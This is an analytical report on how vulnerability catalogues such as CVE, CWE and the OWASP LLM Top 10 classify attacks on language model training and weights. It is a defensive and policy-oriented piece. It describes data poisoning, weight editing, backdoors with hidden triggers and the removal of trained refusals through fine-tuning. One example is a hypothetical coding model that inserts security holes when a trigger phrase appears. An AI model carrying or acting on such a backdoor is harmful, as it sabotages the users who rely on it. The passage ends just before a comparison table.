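# Where software security taxonomies fit, and fail to fit, attacks on AI model weights and training

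## Software security catalogues and the making of a language model

Software security taxonomies are public schemes for naming, sorting and scoring flaws in computer programs. Security teams almost everywhere use four of them: the OWASP Top 10 lists, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) combines several of them. All of them date from a time when software meant instructions that a programmer wrote and could correct.

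A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, does not fit that description well. Ordinary code runs it, but its responses depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training rather than written by hand. Someone who tampers with the training data or the weights can change what the model does without changing any code. The organisations that maintain the catalogues are still working out how much of this tampering their categories cover.

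### Who keeps the catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, launched CVE in 1999 to give each publicly known flaw a single identifier, so that people could be sure they were discussing the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. MITRE is still the programme's secretariat, according to its *Contacting the CVE Program*, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. MITRE assigns some identifiers itself, as do CNAs, which are organisations that may assign them within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software suppliers that number the flaws in their own products, and others are open-source foundations, bug bounty companies or national response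 teams.

CWE grew out of MITRE's work on CVE. To build CVE, MITRE's staff had to sort flaws into rough groups, which MITRE's *History* says were too coarse for companies that sell tools for checking code. CWE, which first appeared in 2006, sorts flaws into finer types that aren't tied to any product. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary page from an open-source security foundation, explains that each type gets a CWE number, while a specific flaw in a specific product gets a CVE number once it is public.

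OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write security guidance. Its Top 10, first published in 2003, ranks the main risks to web applications in broad categories. MITRE publishes a rival ranking, the CWE Top 25. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes the OWASP list as more general and centred on the web, and the Top 25 as detailed enough for a programmer to act on. OWASP has since written lists for other kinds of software, including one for applications that use large language models, with editions dated 2023, 2025 and 2026.

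CVSS scores vulnerabilities but does not list them. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, runs the NVD. The database copies new CVE records, typically within an hour, and NIST staff then "enrich" some of them. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a staff member reads the public references, attaches a CWE type, adds a CVSS score if the record lacks one, and writes a machine-readable statement of which products and versions the flaw affects. A second person checks the result. Companies' scanning tools can then match the statement against the companies' installed software.

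### One bug, from discovery to patch

LiteLLM is a gateway that companies place between their applications and the AI providers they pay, so it holds the keys to those accounts. A flaw from April 2026 affected how certain versions checked a caller's key. They pasted the key directly into the text of a database query. This is called an SQL injection flaw, after the language of database queries. If outside text goes into a query unprotected, the database may treat part of it as a command. Anyone who could reach the gateway could read the database without logging in, and perhaps alter it.

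Tencent's YunDing Security Lab found the bug, according to OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), a copy of the public advisory. The report came through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding bugs. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and technology chief, Jaffer, say their team released a patched version before publishing anything. The small patch passes the key to the database as a separate parameter, which the database never reads as a command.

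The advisory appeared on GitHub on 24 April. GitHub, which is also a CNA, reserved the identifier CVE-2026-42208 the next day. The full record appeared on 8 May, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). The CVE Program requires each record to name at least one affected product, a vulnerability type or cause, and a public reference, and it recommends using CWE for the type. GitHub chose CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89* classes SQL injection as a "base" weakness, one specific enough to come with methods of detection and prevention.

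GitHub's advisory scores the flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0. Both scores are high because an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or help from a user, and do serious damage. They are base scores, which don't account for where a particular copy of LiteLLM runs. Dholakia and Jaffer point out that the practical impact depends on network exposure, database permissions and what the database holds.

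The NVD listed the record on 8 May too. In NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, as it stood that month, the score and the CWE label both came from GitHub, and there was no CVSS 4.0 assessment from NIST itself. OWASP has no page for the bug because it ranks categories and does not record single flaws, but the bug's type, CWE-89, connects it to the OWASP Top 10. CyStack's *CWE-89*, a page in a security vendor's database, places the type under "Injection", fifth in the 2025 edition, and counts 2,683 vulnerabilities of this type in 365 days.

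Attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*, which puts the first attacks at about 26 April. A team that relied only on the published CVE record would have learned of the flaw about twelve days after the first attacks. On 8 May CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used and set a deadline of 11 May for action.

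The system worked, though late. Every affected copy of LiteLLM contained the same mistake, the supplier could replace the faulty lines, and users could fix the problem by upgrading to 1.83.7. Although LiteLLM is AI software, neither the flaw nor the fix involved a model. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to the parts of CWE that matter for AI, notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

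The lateness has a lot to do with the volume of submissions. NIST (2026) reported that submissions to CVE rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but could not clear their backlog. In April 2026 the agency stopped trying to analyse every record and began giving priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software the federal government uses, and critical software. It also no longer routinely adds its own score where a CNA has supplied one.

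The flow of new CVEs has since grown. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported more than 67,000 by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and attributed the increase to AI-assisted research. The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

The institutions that run these catalogues are in flux. CVE nearly lost its US government funding in 2025, and CISA has now proposed a new framework for the programme to make its records more accurate. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. New categories for AI would therefore add work for organisations that are already overstretched.

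### How developers make a language model

Work on a language model begins with pre-training. The developer gathers so much text, much of it from the public web, that no staff could read more than a small fraction of it. A program feeds the text to the model piece by piece. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct answer more likely. For a large model, this takes thousands of chips weeks or months.

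In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into anything, because it can be enough to publish or edit pages that the developer will later collect.

After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often written or rated by people. Attackers can poison this stage too, through a shared dataset, a dishonest contractor or the ratings that users submit. The smaller set is easier to guard, but each planted example makes up a larger share of it.

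Developers train safeguards in much the same way. They reward the model for refusing harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, until it usually refuses them. Many also add filters that block certain inputs and outputs, but these are ordinary software outside the model. The trained safeguards are stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so there is no separate part that a developer could lock.

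After training, the developer saves the weights in one or more files and chooses how to distribute the model. Some companies keep the files and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People who download these models often compress or adapt them and upload the results, so many versions in circulation were published by someone other than the original developer.

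Weight editing can happen at this point. The attacker changes the model's behaviour by altering its stored numbers directly rather than through ordinary training. The attacker then needs either write access to a file that others use or a way to get them to download the altered copy. The aim may be to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

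Removal of safeguards comes last in the sequence. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. Some people get the same result by editing the weights, so the two kinds of attack overlap in method. Companies that keep their weights private may still face the problem if they sell fine-tuning as a service. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model is changing a copy they were free to take, on their own machine, which makes this the hardest of the three cases to describe as a break-in.

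A reviewer could point to the faulty line in LiteLLM's source code, but a file of weights has no such line, and a developer who learns that a model is poisoned may have to retrain it.

### Attack, weakness, vulnerability, risk, incident

Each catalogue covers a different one of these five things, but security writers use the words for them loosely, which causes some of the confusion over AI.

| Term | Meaning | In the LiteLLM case | Where to look it up |
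|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | What someone does to cause harm | Sending the gateway a specially built key | MITRE's separate lists of attacks |
| Weakness | A type of flaw that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products | Pasting outside text into a database query | CWE |
| Vulnerability | A particular exploitable flaw in a particular product | That mistake in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | CVE, with a CVSS score |
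| Risk | The harm someone stands to suffer, and how likely it is | A company losing the provider keys in its gateway | OWASP, in broad categories |
| Incident | Something that has actually happened | The exploitation of late April 2026 | None of the five; CISA's list marks flaws that attackers have used |

"SQL injection" names both an attack and the weakness that allows it, and the weakness is easy to state, so confusing the two does little harm. With data poisoning, the attack is clear, but it is less obvious what the developer did wrong. Models are supposed to learn from the text collected for training, and nearly every large model is trained on text that nobody has checked. As of CWE version 4.20, from April 2026, MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses underneath them, and that much recent research has concentrated on the attacks. Even good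 research of this kind is hard to fit into a catalogue of weaknesses.

### Three forms of misfit

A misfit occurs when an attack is within a catalogue's scope but the catalogue handles it badly. An omission alone is not a failure; CWE, for example, leaves out incidents on purpose. Misfits can occur in three ways.

A software security catalogue may have no entry for an attack on a model's training. MITRE marks four of the 944 weaknesses in CWE 4.20 as specific to AI. Those four concern deceptive inputs, unchecked outputs, the construction of prompts and the settings used when a model runs, so an analyst classifying a poisoned training set would have to use an entry written for something else.

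An analyst may also file an attack under an entry whose remedies do not address it. CWE-502, for example, covers programs that load untrusted data without adequate checks, which can let a malicious file run code. They might well put a backdoored weight file there, but the usual remedy is a safer file format, and the altered weights would still load from a safe format.

Finally, the catalogue may merge the attack with others that need different defences. Under one CVE Program rule, a CNA may treat trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply chain compromises as vulnerabilities. SC Media reports that attackers put malicious code into the LiteLLM package itself in March 2026, a few weeks before the SQL injection bug. The rule would cover both that package and a weight file with a hidden trigger, and people would call both backdoored, but a code scan could find the malicious code in the package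 and would find nothing in the weight file.

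## What the CVE and CWE catalogues accept

The CVE Program revised its rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) in August 2026, and the new version, 4.2.0, does not exclude AI models. A CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because a flaw is in an AI system or a cloud service. CNAs otherwise have a lot of discretion, since many of the rules that apply to models are recommendations or options.

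The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses and also "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The word "behaviors" helps to include poisoned models, which behave badly without a faulty line of code. The programme defines "product" in a separate glossary, but hosted services clearly count, because a CNA must attach a special tag to any record whose products all exist only as hosted services.

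The rules for CVE identifiers are looser than many people in security assume. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, Keller writes that traditional schemes presuppose a product defect with a clear root cause, affected versions and a vendor responsible for a fix. He says model poisoning typically gets no CVE identifier because it concerns how a system behaves and offers no discrete defect to patch. That may well describe current practice.

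In a hypothetical case, a company releases an open-weight model for writing code. Months later, a researcher shows that the model writes code with a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and traces this behavior to web pages that someone planted before training.

### Four supposed conditions

A CVE record for this model would have to name at least one affected product. The rules list supplier names, version numbers and dates as examples of ways to identify a product, so the model's release name might be enough even if nobody knew who had published it. A CNA can list a product's status as "unknown" when people suspect a flaw but nobody has investigated, which would suit other models whose developers may have collected the same pages. A record about the pages alone would be much harder to justify.

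The flaw should have a security impact. One listed example of impact is a violation of a security policy. The policy can be implicit, so the rule that a coding model must not sabotage its users' code counts even if nobody wrote it down. Security impact is harder to judge when planted text makes a model misreport a date or praise a brand of shoes. That is a failure of integrity in some sense, but a CNA could reasonably accept or reject it as a vulnerability.

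When several products share vulnerable code, such as a faulty library, a CNA must give them a single CVE identifier. But a vulnerability is by definition an instance of a weakness, so something must be wrong with a particular product. The general fact that language models learn whatever is in their training text belongs in CWE, if it belongs in either catalogue.

The wording about shared code is hard to apply to weights, which are not code in the ordinary sense. People who fine-tune the coding model and upload the results may still pass on the bad habit. A CNA should assign each product a separate identifier if it is unsure whether they share vulnerable code, which could mean hundreds for a popular model, but only one identifier if it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently. It isn't obvious which case a family of fine-tuned models would fall under. A clean release of the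 original would not repair the copies, because each owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available, even in products whose suppliers no longer issue fixes. A CNA should disclose a flaw and assign it an ID if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk, but the potential for significant harm is a sufficient reason by itself.

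The rules as written would allow a CVE record for the invented model. The practical case for a record would be weaker if the company had kept the weights private and sold access to the model, because it could replace the weights on its own servers and customers would have nothing to install. The rules would still allow a record, with the tag for hosted services. However, a CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody intends to make public, and the rules recommend disclosure but don't require it, even for serious flaws.

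### Malicious products and permitted changes

Several rules deal with flaws that someone added on purpose, or that appear only because someone changed the product. The programme did not write these rules for model weights, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Case | What the CNA does | Nearest case among models |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose malicious code | Must not treat it as a vulnerability | A model that someone trains from the start to do harm |
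| A product that someone has modified to make it malicious | May treat it as a vulnerability | A doctored copy of a well-known model |
| A flaw that someone built in for teaching or research | Must not assign an identifier | A researcher's demonstration model with a backdoor |
| A well-documented or commonly understood change of settings by an authorised user | Should not treat it as a vulnerability | Fine-tuning one's own copy until it stops refusing |
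| A way past a defence that is imperfect by nature | Should not treat it as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | A way past trained refusals, or past a filter |

Whether a backdoored weight file counts may therefore depend on its history, even though users would need the same protection either way. An attacker who alters a popular model and uploads the result has modified a product to make it malicious. An attacker who trains a model with the same backdoor and releases it under a new name has arguably modified nothing. A CNA might treat that second file as malware, although a weight file is not really code.

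Under the exemption for research, a backdoored model published to prove that an attack is possible cannot have a CVE identifier, because its publisher put the flaw there deliberately. There may be extensive proof that a method works but no CVE record of it until someone finds the same kind of backdoor in a product that people use.

Removal of safeguards has the weakest case for inclusion. A person who downloads an open-weight model is an authorised user, and it is well known that further training can change how a model responds. The rule about authorised users covers changes to configuration and changes made while the product runs. Fine-tuning is not quite either, but no other rule fits better. The most familiar kind of security impact is an increase in an attacker's access, and removing the safeguards from one's own copy gives nobody access to anyone else's system.

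The rule on imperfect defences, which the programme reworded in August 2026, supports the same conclusion. A supplier could argue that trained refusals were never a firm barrier. The best reply would be that a safeguard is "fundamentally ineffective" if every owner of the weights can remove it, and so falls under the rule's exception. This argument is stronger than it first appears, but a supplier has little reason to accept it, because that would mean admitting the same about every open-weight model it has released.

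Fine-tuning services are a more promising case. If a company checks customers' training examples and forbids customers to remove safeguards, it has an explicit policy that can be violated. A way around its checks might then count as a flaw in the service.

### Who decides

Because the rules leave this much to judgement, the outcome depends heavily on who decides. The CNA with the most appropriate scope decides first, and that is often the supplier. If the supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. A developer's statement that its own model was poisoned would therefore probably be enough for the poisoning to count as a vulnerability.

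*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that more than 80% of the relevant policies treated data poisoning as eligible for reporting, though it counted only seven mentions of the attack. A vendor that accepts a report may not publish a CVE record for it. OpenAI (2025), for example, limits its CVE policy to technical security vulnerabilities.

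If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign it an identifier or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, which oversees a group of CNAs and can direct a "CNA of last resort", such as MITRE, to assign one. Flaws in fine-tuned models from anonymous uploaders would probably also reach a CNA of last resort. These authorities already have trouble with software that has no owner. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA explained that they may have to decide on incomplete technical information, and that responsibility for abandoned projects can be unclear (CVE Program, 2026).

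A supplier cannot always keep a finding out of the CVE catalogue. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which approves the programme's rules, reviewed a dispute in which a supplier's CNA had not at first regarded a researcher's finding as a vulnerability. Another CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. The minutes do not identify the product. Some members remarked that such decisions can be ambiguous when the guidance does not clearly cover the case. The guidance usually does not clearly cover cases involving weights.

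If a CNA is still in doubt after an honest effort, it should assign the identifier so that people have a name for the "vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus forms around such issues, the programme must consider changing its rules. CNAs may also recognise new types of vulnerability as the world changes. The rules give the examples of encryption methods that became insecure as computers got faster and unencrypted protocols that people used to tolerate. Training on unchecked web text is normal practice now, but it could become a recognised flaw once customers expect something better.

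### Seventeen weaknesses

CNAs should take a record's vulnerability type from CWE, but they may describe it in their own words, so a gap in CWE does not block a record. However, a team searching or counting by CWE number could miss a record described this way.

MITRE added a guide to AI, CWE-1448, in version 4.20 of CWE. The guide is a view, CWE's term for a selection of entries for a particular set of readers, and contains 17 weaknesses. The four specific to AI make up category CWE-1446, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*.

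| Entry | What goes wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product fails to notice or handle inputs, such as images, that someone has altered so that it misrecognises them | The model receives an input |
| CWE-1426 | The product does not adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | The model has produced an output |
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in such a way that the model confuses a user's text with the developer's instructions (prompt injection) | The application assembles a prompt |
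| CWE-1434 | The product runs the model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Someone configures the model for use |

None of the four deals with training data, fine-tuning or the integrity of weights.

The other 13 are in category CWE-1447, *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI*. Seven involve outside text that software may treat as a command, program code, a template or part of a web page. In the remaining six, a product lets outsiders reach files beyond a permitted folder, accepts dangerous uploads, loads untrusted data, fetches addresses an attacker chooses, runs with more privileges than it needs, or skips an authorisation check.

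SQL injection, the flaw in LiteLLM, is not among the 17, although its CWE entry has gained an AI-related example, according to Cisco. Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence has a seat on the leadership committee of CWE's AI Working Group. The sorting is also odd because MITRE lists CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 both as specific to AI and as general software weaknesses. MITRE expects to update the view often.

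The general entries cover some of the ways an attacker might reach a model. If a storage server skips its authorisation check and someone overwrites a weight file, CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", correctly describes the mistake and how to fix it. It does not apply when an attacker publishes web pages and waits for a developer to collect them for training, because nobody has bypassed a check. It also does not cover what to do about the altered weights once the server is secure.

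An analyst classifying a backdoored model might be tempted to use one of two AI-specific entries. CWE-1039 fits some backdoors almost word for word, since an image with a hidden trigger is an input designed to make a system misclassify it. However, the entry also covers models that are easy to fool but haven't been tampered with. Better handling of odd inputs may help with both kinds of model, while tracing the source of the weights helps only with tampering. CWE-1426 would fit the invented coding model if a product used the model's code without checking it. Checking the code would be worthwhile because it would limit the damage, but the backdoor would remain in the model and could affect the next product that used it.

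An analyst can't use CWE-1446 or CWE-1448 to label the flaw as AI-specific either, because MITRE prohibits using views and categories to classify real vulnerabilities. MITRE advises that one of the broader entries, known as pillars and classes, might still apply to a weakness that is unique to AI and has no entry of its own. These are the most abstract weaknesses in CWE, above the "base" level of SQL injection, so the label would be valid but would give a defender little to act on.

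### Control, data and behaviour

In a "Research Gap" note accompanying the AI view, MITRE explains why the coverage is thin. It cites the difficulty of telling attacks from weaknesses and a disagreement about control and data. In ordinary software, control is the instructions a program follows, and data is the material those instructions work on. SQL injection is a failure to keep the two apart, and LiteLLM's patch separated them again. A language model has no comparable boundary, because instructions and material reach it in the same stream of text and its behaviour itself comes from data.

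MITRE replies that the distinction may be less fundamental than AI researchers think. Most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, and for that purpose it matters little whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or something learned from data.

MITRE's view seems right as a principle for deciding what belongs in the catalogue. A company whose coding agent leaks a password suffers the same loss whether the cause was a careless programmer or a planted web page. The view also fits the CVE definition, which refers to "conditions or behaviors". It weakens the claim that poisoning inherently falls outside these catalogues, and if MITRE is right, it could add the missing entry.

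The view is less convincing for remedies, which are much of the reason for listing weaknesses. A programmer can rewrite an unsafe database query, but a backdoored weight file has no faulty line to rewrite, and ordinary tests may never include the trigger. An entry covering both would need two almost entirely different sets of advice.

Another problem is that all four AI-specific entries begin with "The product" and describe something it does, or fails to do, in use. With poisoning, the failure is the developer's and happens earlier. MITRE could treat the training software as the product and define the weakness as training on text from outside sources without adequate checks. That entry would apply to nearly every large model, so it would help people tell good practice from bad only if MITRE could also specify which checks are adequate.

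Instances of the weakness would then be hard to record in CVE. CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, and a developer may well keep its training software private. The record would have to name the released model, as in the invented case.

### A playbook in draft

A group in the CVE Program has been working on these questions since 2024. It began with a few informal meetings and was meeting regularly before the CVE Board (2024) voted on it. In early 2025 the group surveyed its members about which AI cases should receive an identifier, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Board, 2025). The group was also trying to agree on how to distinguish terms such as model, system, architecture and parameters (which include the weights).

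On 8 January 2025 the CVE Board agreed to present the group's findings in a blog post, partly so that later formal guidance would not surprise people. The post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", appeared on 18 February, and MITRE lists it among the references for its AI view.

According to Keller's second-hand account of the group's early conclusions, a prompt injection that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify for an identifier, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functionality could. A backdoor in a model's weights is clearly hidden functionality, so it might also qualify. However, the group drew this distinction for prompt injection and may not have meant it to extend to weights.

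Work on fuller guidance, a "playbook" for CNAs, went slowly. According to the CVE Board's notes of 30 April 2025, the group would review a first draft in May, but later Board minutes give July as the date for the first draft. The draft the Board discussed on 1 October 2025 was meant for organisations that release products containing AI, and concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in how programs load model files. Members asked for more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

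The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly blames the theft of weights on the access controls of the surrounding service. The group's claim is probably accurate about the reports that CNAs receive, but it is weaker evidence about where the flaws are. Researchers have less reason to report flaws to which CNAs seldom assign CVE IDs, and attackers who plant backdoors try to hide them, so the reports would look much the same whether flaws in weights were rare or just hard to find and report.

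There is no sign that the programme has published the playbook. At the end of October 2025, the Board's review of a workshop for CNAs listed AI-related vulnerabilities among the subjects that needed deeper coverage next time. The programme's public work on AI in 2026 has mostly been about the many flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. These were the subject of the July forum, for which more than 700 people registered, although a few of their comments mentioned gaps in categorisation and in frameworks for AI risk. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* also deals with these flaws. It is a six-month trial in which leading AI companies would assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover. Participants must supply a complete CWE classification for each one.

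## How the OWASP lists handle training and weights

CWE has no entry for data poisoning, but OWASP has had one since 2023, in its Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications. An OWASP entry describes a broad risk and suggests remedies, so a team can use it without identifying an affected product or a faulty line of code. This suits attacks on training better than CWE's narrower entries do. Over three editions, OWASP has widened its poisoning entry but dropped its separate entry for model theft.

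| Risk | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | LLM03, Training Data Poisoning | LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning |
| Models and data from outside suppliers | LLM05, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM03, Supply Chain | LLM04, Supply Chain |
| Theft of a model | LLM10, Model Theft | Part of LLM10, Unbounded Consumption | Part of LLM06, Unbounded Consumption |

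OWASP released the first edition on 1 August 2023. According to Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for AI applications, the 2025 edition is dated 18 November 2024 and the 2026 edition is dated 3 August 2026. The 2026 ranking combines a practitioner vote with a record of incidents.

Reports disagree about the 2026 order. Cyber Security News puts poisoning fourth and Unbounded Consumption tenth, their places in 2025. OWASP's own material supports the order in the table. The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide, cites the poisoning entry as LLM05:2026 in *3. Development-time threats*. OWASP's chart of the changes, reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, shows Unbounded Consumption rising from tenth to sixth. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order as Respan.

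### From poisoned data to poisoned models

OWASP's 2023 entry *LLM03* covered the manipulation of data used for pre-training, fine-tuning or "embedding", which turns text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. OWASP advised both model developers and people who use someone else's model to check where training data came from, filter out suspicious examples, stop the model from collecting data from unintended sources, and watch for odd behaviour during and after training.

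The 2025 edition added "Model" to the title of OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, but the entry's definition still mentions only manipulated data. The text below the definition also warns that a model from a public repository may contain malware that runs when someone loads the file, and that poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is hard to detect by testing.

The remedies did not widen as much. Most of the ten, such as vetting data vendors and recording changes to each dataset, concern data. Some would also help against an edited weight file, such as comparing the model's answers with trusted sources or hiring people to attack it. But none of the ten involves checking that a weight file is the one its developer released.

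OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers ready-made models from outside suppliers and the risks of new fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which produces a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour. The 2026 version also covers models that are not what their publishers claimed, and Respan's summary recommends signatures and file hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents.

A backdoored model that a company downloads therefore belongs under both LLM04 and LLM05. The supply chain advice is much more useful if someone altered the file after its developer signed it than if the developer is dishonest, because a valid signature on a backdoored file proves only who published it. If the developer is dishonest, the company has to rely on testing the model's behaviour.

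### Fine-tuning subversion

In 2026 OWASP extended the poisoning entry again. According to Respan, the entry now covers poisoning wherever someone collects, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, including the documents an application looks up to help a model answer. It also covers "fine-tuning subversion", which means using fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards or install a trigger.

OWASP considered adding new categories but decided against it. Respan says OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it, and that the incidents behind the new risks had happened before there was a category for them. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security vendor Mend.io, calls this the right editorial decision. The list has only ten places, so any new entry would also have had to replace or absorb another.

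The drawback is that fine-tuning subversion groups together people with different problems. If an attacker slips bad examples into a company's fine-tuning data, the company is the victim and can protect itself by checking the data. If a person downloads an open-weight model and trains it until it stops refusing, that person chose the data, so checking its quality won't help anyone. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can screen customers' examples and test the resulting models, but the customer may be the attacker.

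A firm that builds an application only needs to know whether the version of the model it is about to install still has its safeguards, which is again a question about the supplier. Classifying the removal of safeguards as poisoning gives the problem a name on a widely read list, which neither CWE nor CVE does, but the name doesn't lead to a single set of defences.

OWASP also links its categories to other catalogues. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the new edition replaces the links after each entry with one appendix, which maps all ten risks to fixed versions of nine frameworks. These include CWE and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

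The poisoning entry closely matches ATLAS technique AML.T0020, "Poison Training Data". CWE 4.20 has no equivalent, so a mapping to that version can only point to a related weakness, such as a missing authorisation check.

### What became of Model Theft

OWASP's 2023 list included Model Theft (*LLM10*), a category it later merged into another. The entry described several ways to steal a model. An intruder could exploit a badly configured network to reach the company's store of models, or a disgruntled employee could leak the files. An attacker could also send the model many chosen questions and train another model on the answers.

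OWASP noted that nobody can fully replicate a language model by querying it, partly because some of its answers will be nonsense. Someone who takes the weight file, by contrast, has the model itself. The entry listed nine remedies, with strong access control on model repositories and training environments first and query rate limits seventh.

The 2025 edition combined Model Theft with Model Denial of Service, a category about overloading a model, under the new name Unbounded Consumption. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* justifies this on the grounds that attempts to disrupt a service, run up its owner's bills or clone a model's behaviour "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability", namely that users can run the model too freely. It is reasonable to group attacks by the failure that makes them possible, rather than by their result as the old entry did.

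But stealing a weight file does not depend on that failure. The examples no longer include the intruder in the network or the disgruntled employee. Three examples related to theft remain: extracting a model through queries, training a functional copy on its answers, and side-channel attacks, which gather information about the weights indirectly. Most of the 15 remedies limit the size, number or cost of requests, or what the answers reveal. The last three, which are close to the 2023 wording, are access control on repositories (number 13), an inventory of models, and controlled deployment. Access control is the most important defence against file theft, but the entry no longer describes that attack.

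Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer support records and sells access to it. A thief opens an account and sends several hundred thousand questions, intending to train a cheaper model on the answers. The company can slow the thief down with quotas and look for unusual patterns of use. It can also make the answers less informative by hiding the probabilities the model assigns to each possible word.

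A second thief steals an engineer's password and downloads the weight file from a storage server. Quotas and spending limits don't help here, because this thief never has to query the company's model. Access control, encryption and a record of who opened the file might help. The thief can also train away the safeguards, or use the copy to practise attacks on the original. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, another page of the AI Exchange, warns that attackers who have a model can prepare such attacks without anyone noticing.

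OWASP's choice is defensible. Stealing a file from a server is an old crime with well-known remedies, and Broken Access Control is already the first category in OWASP's Top 10 for web applications. One could argue that the LLM list should therefore concentrate on newer attacks, such as copying a model by querying it.

That would be a good argument for leaving file theft out altogether and telling readers where it is covered. But Unbounded Consumption still names "model theft" as a consequence and includes a few of the remedies, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the entry covers the whole subject. The 2026 edition is a little clearer, because both Respan and Infosecurity Magazine describe the theft it covers as cloning. The entry's rise from tenth to sixth place had more to do with the cost of running models, so it is not evidence that theft has become a higher priority.

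Sensitive Information Disclosure, second in the 2026 list, is also a poor fit for weights, even though they are proprietary. In Respan's account, the entry covers information that escapes through answers, logs, calls to other programs and similar channels. The usual remedy is to classify and redact what comes out, which does not protect a weights file on a server.

Other organisations still use the old name. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, recommends restricting access to model weights and links this control to "LLM10: Model Theft". RAND may have worked from the 2023 edition, but no entry in the later editions fits the control as well. In the current list, LLM10 is Improper Output Handling, which covers programs that trust a model's output too readily.

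### The AI Exchange

OWASP covers these attacks in much more detail in the AI Exchange, a guide of more than 300 pages on all kinds of AI. Rob van der Veer founded it in 2022, and it now has more than 170 authors. They have also contributed 70 pages to a draft European security standard for the EU AI Act.

The Exchange sorts threats by whether the attacker gets in during development, through ordinary use of the model, or through some other attack on the running system. It divides model poisoning during development into three types. In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the data the model learns from. In development-environment model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights, or the code and settings that produce them. In supply-chain model poisoning, a company uses a trained model that someone has already manipulated.

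The table compares the two OWASP resources on seven cases. The placements under the Top 10 are partly a matter of interpretation because its categories are broad.

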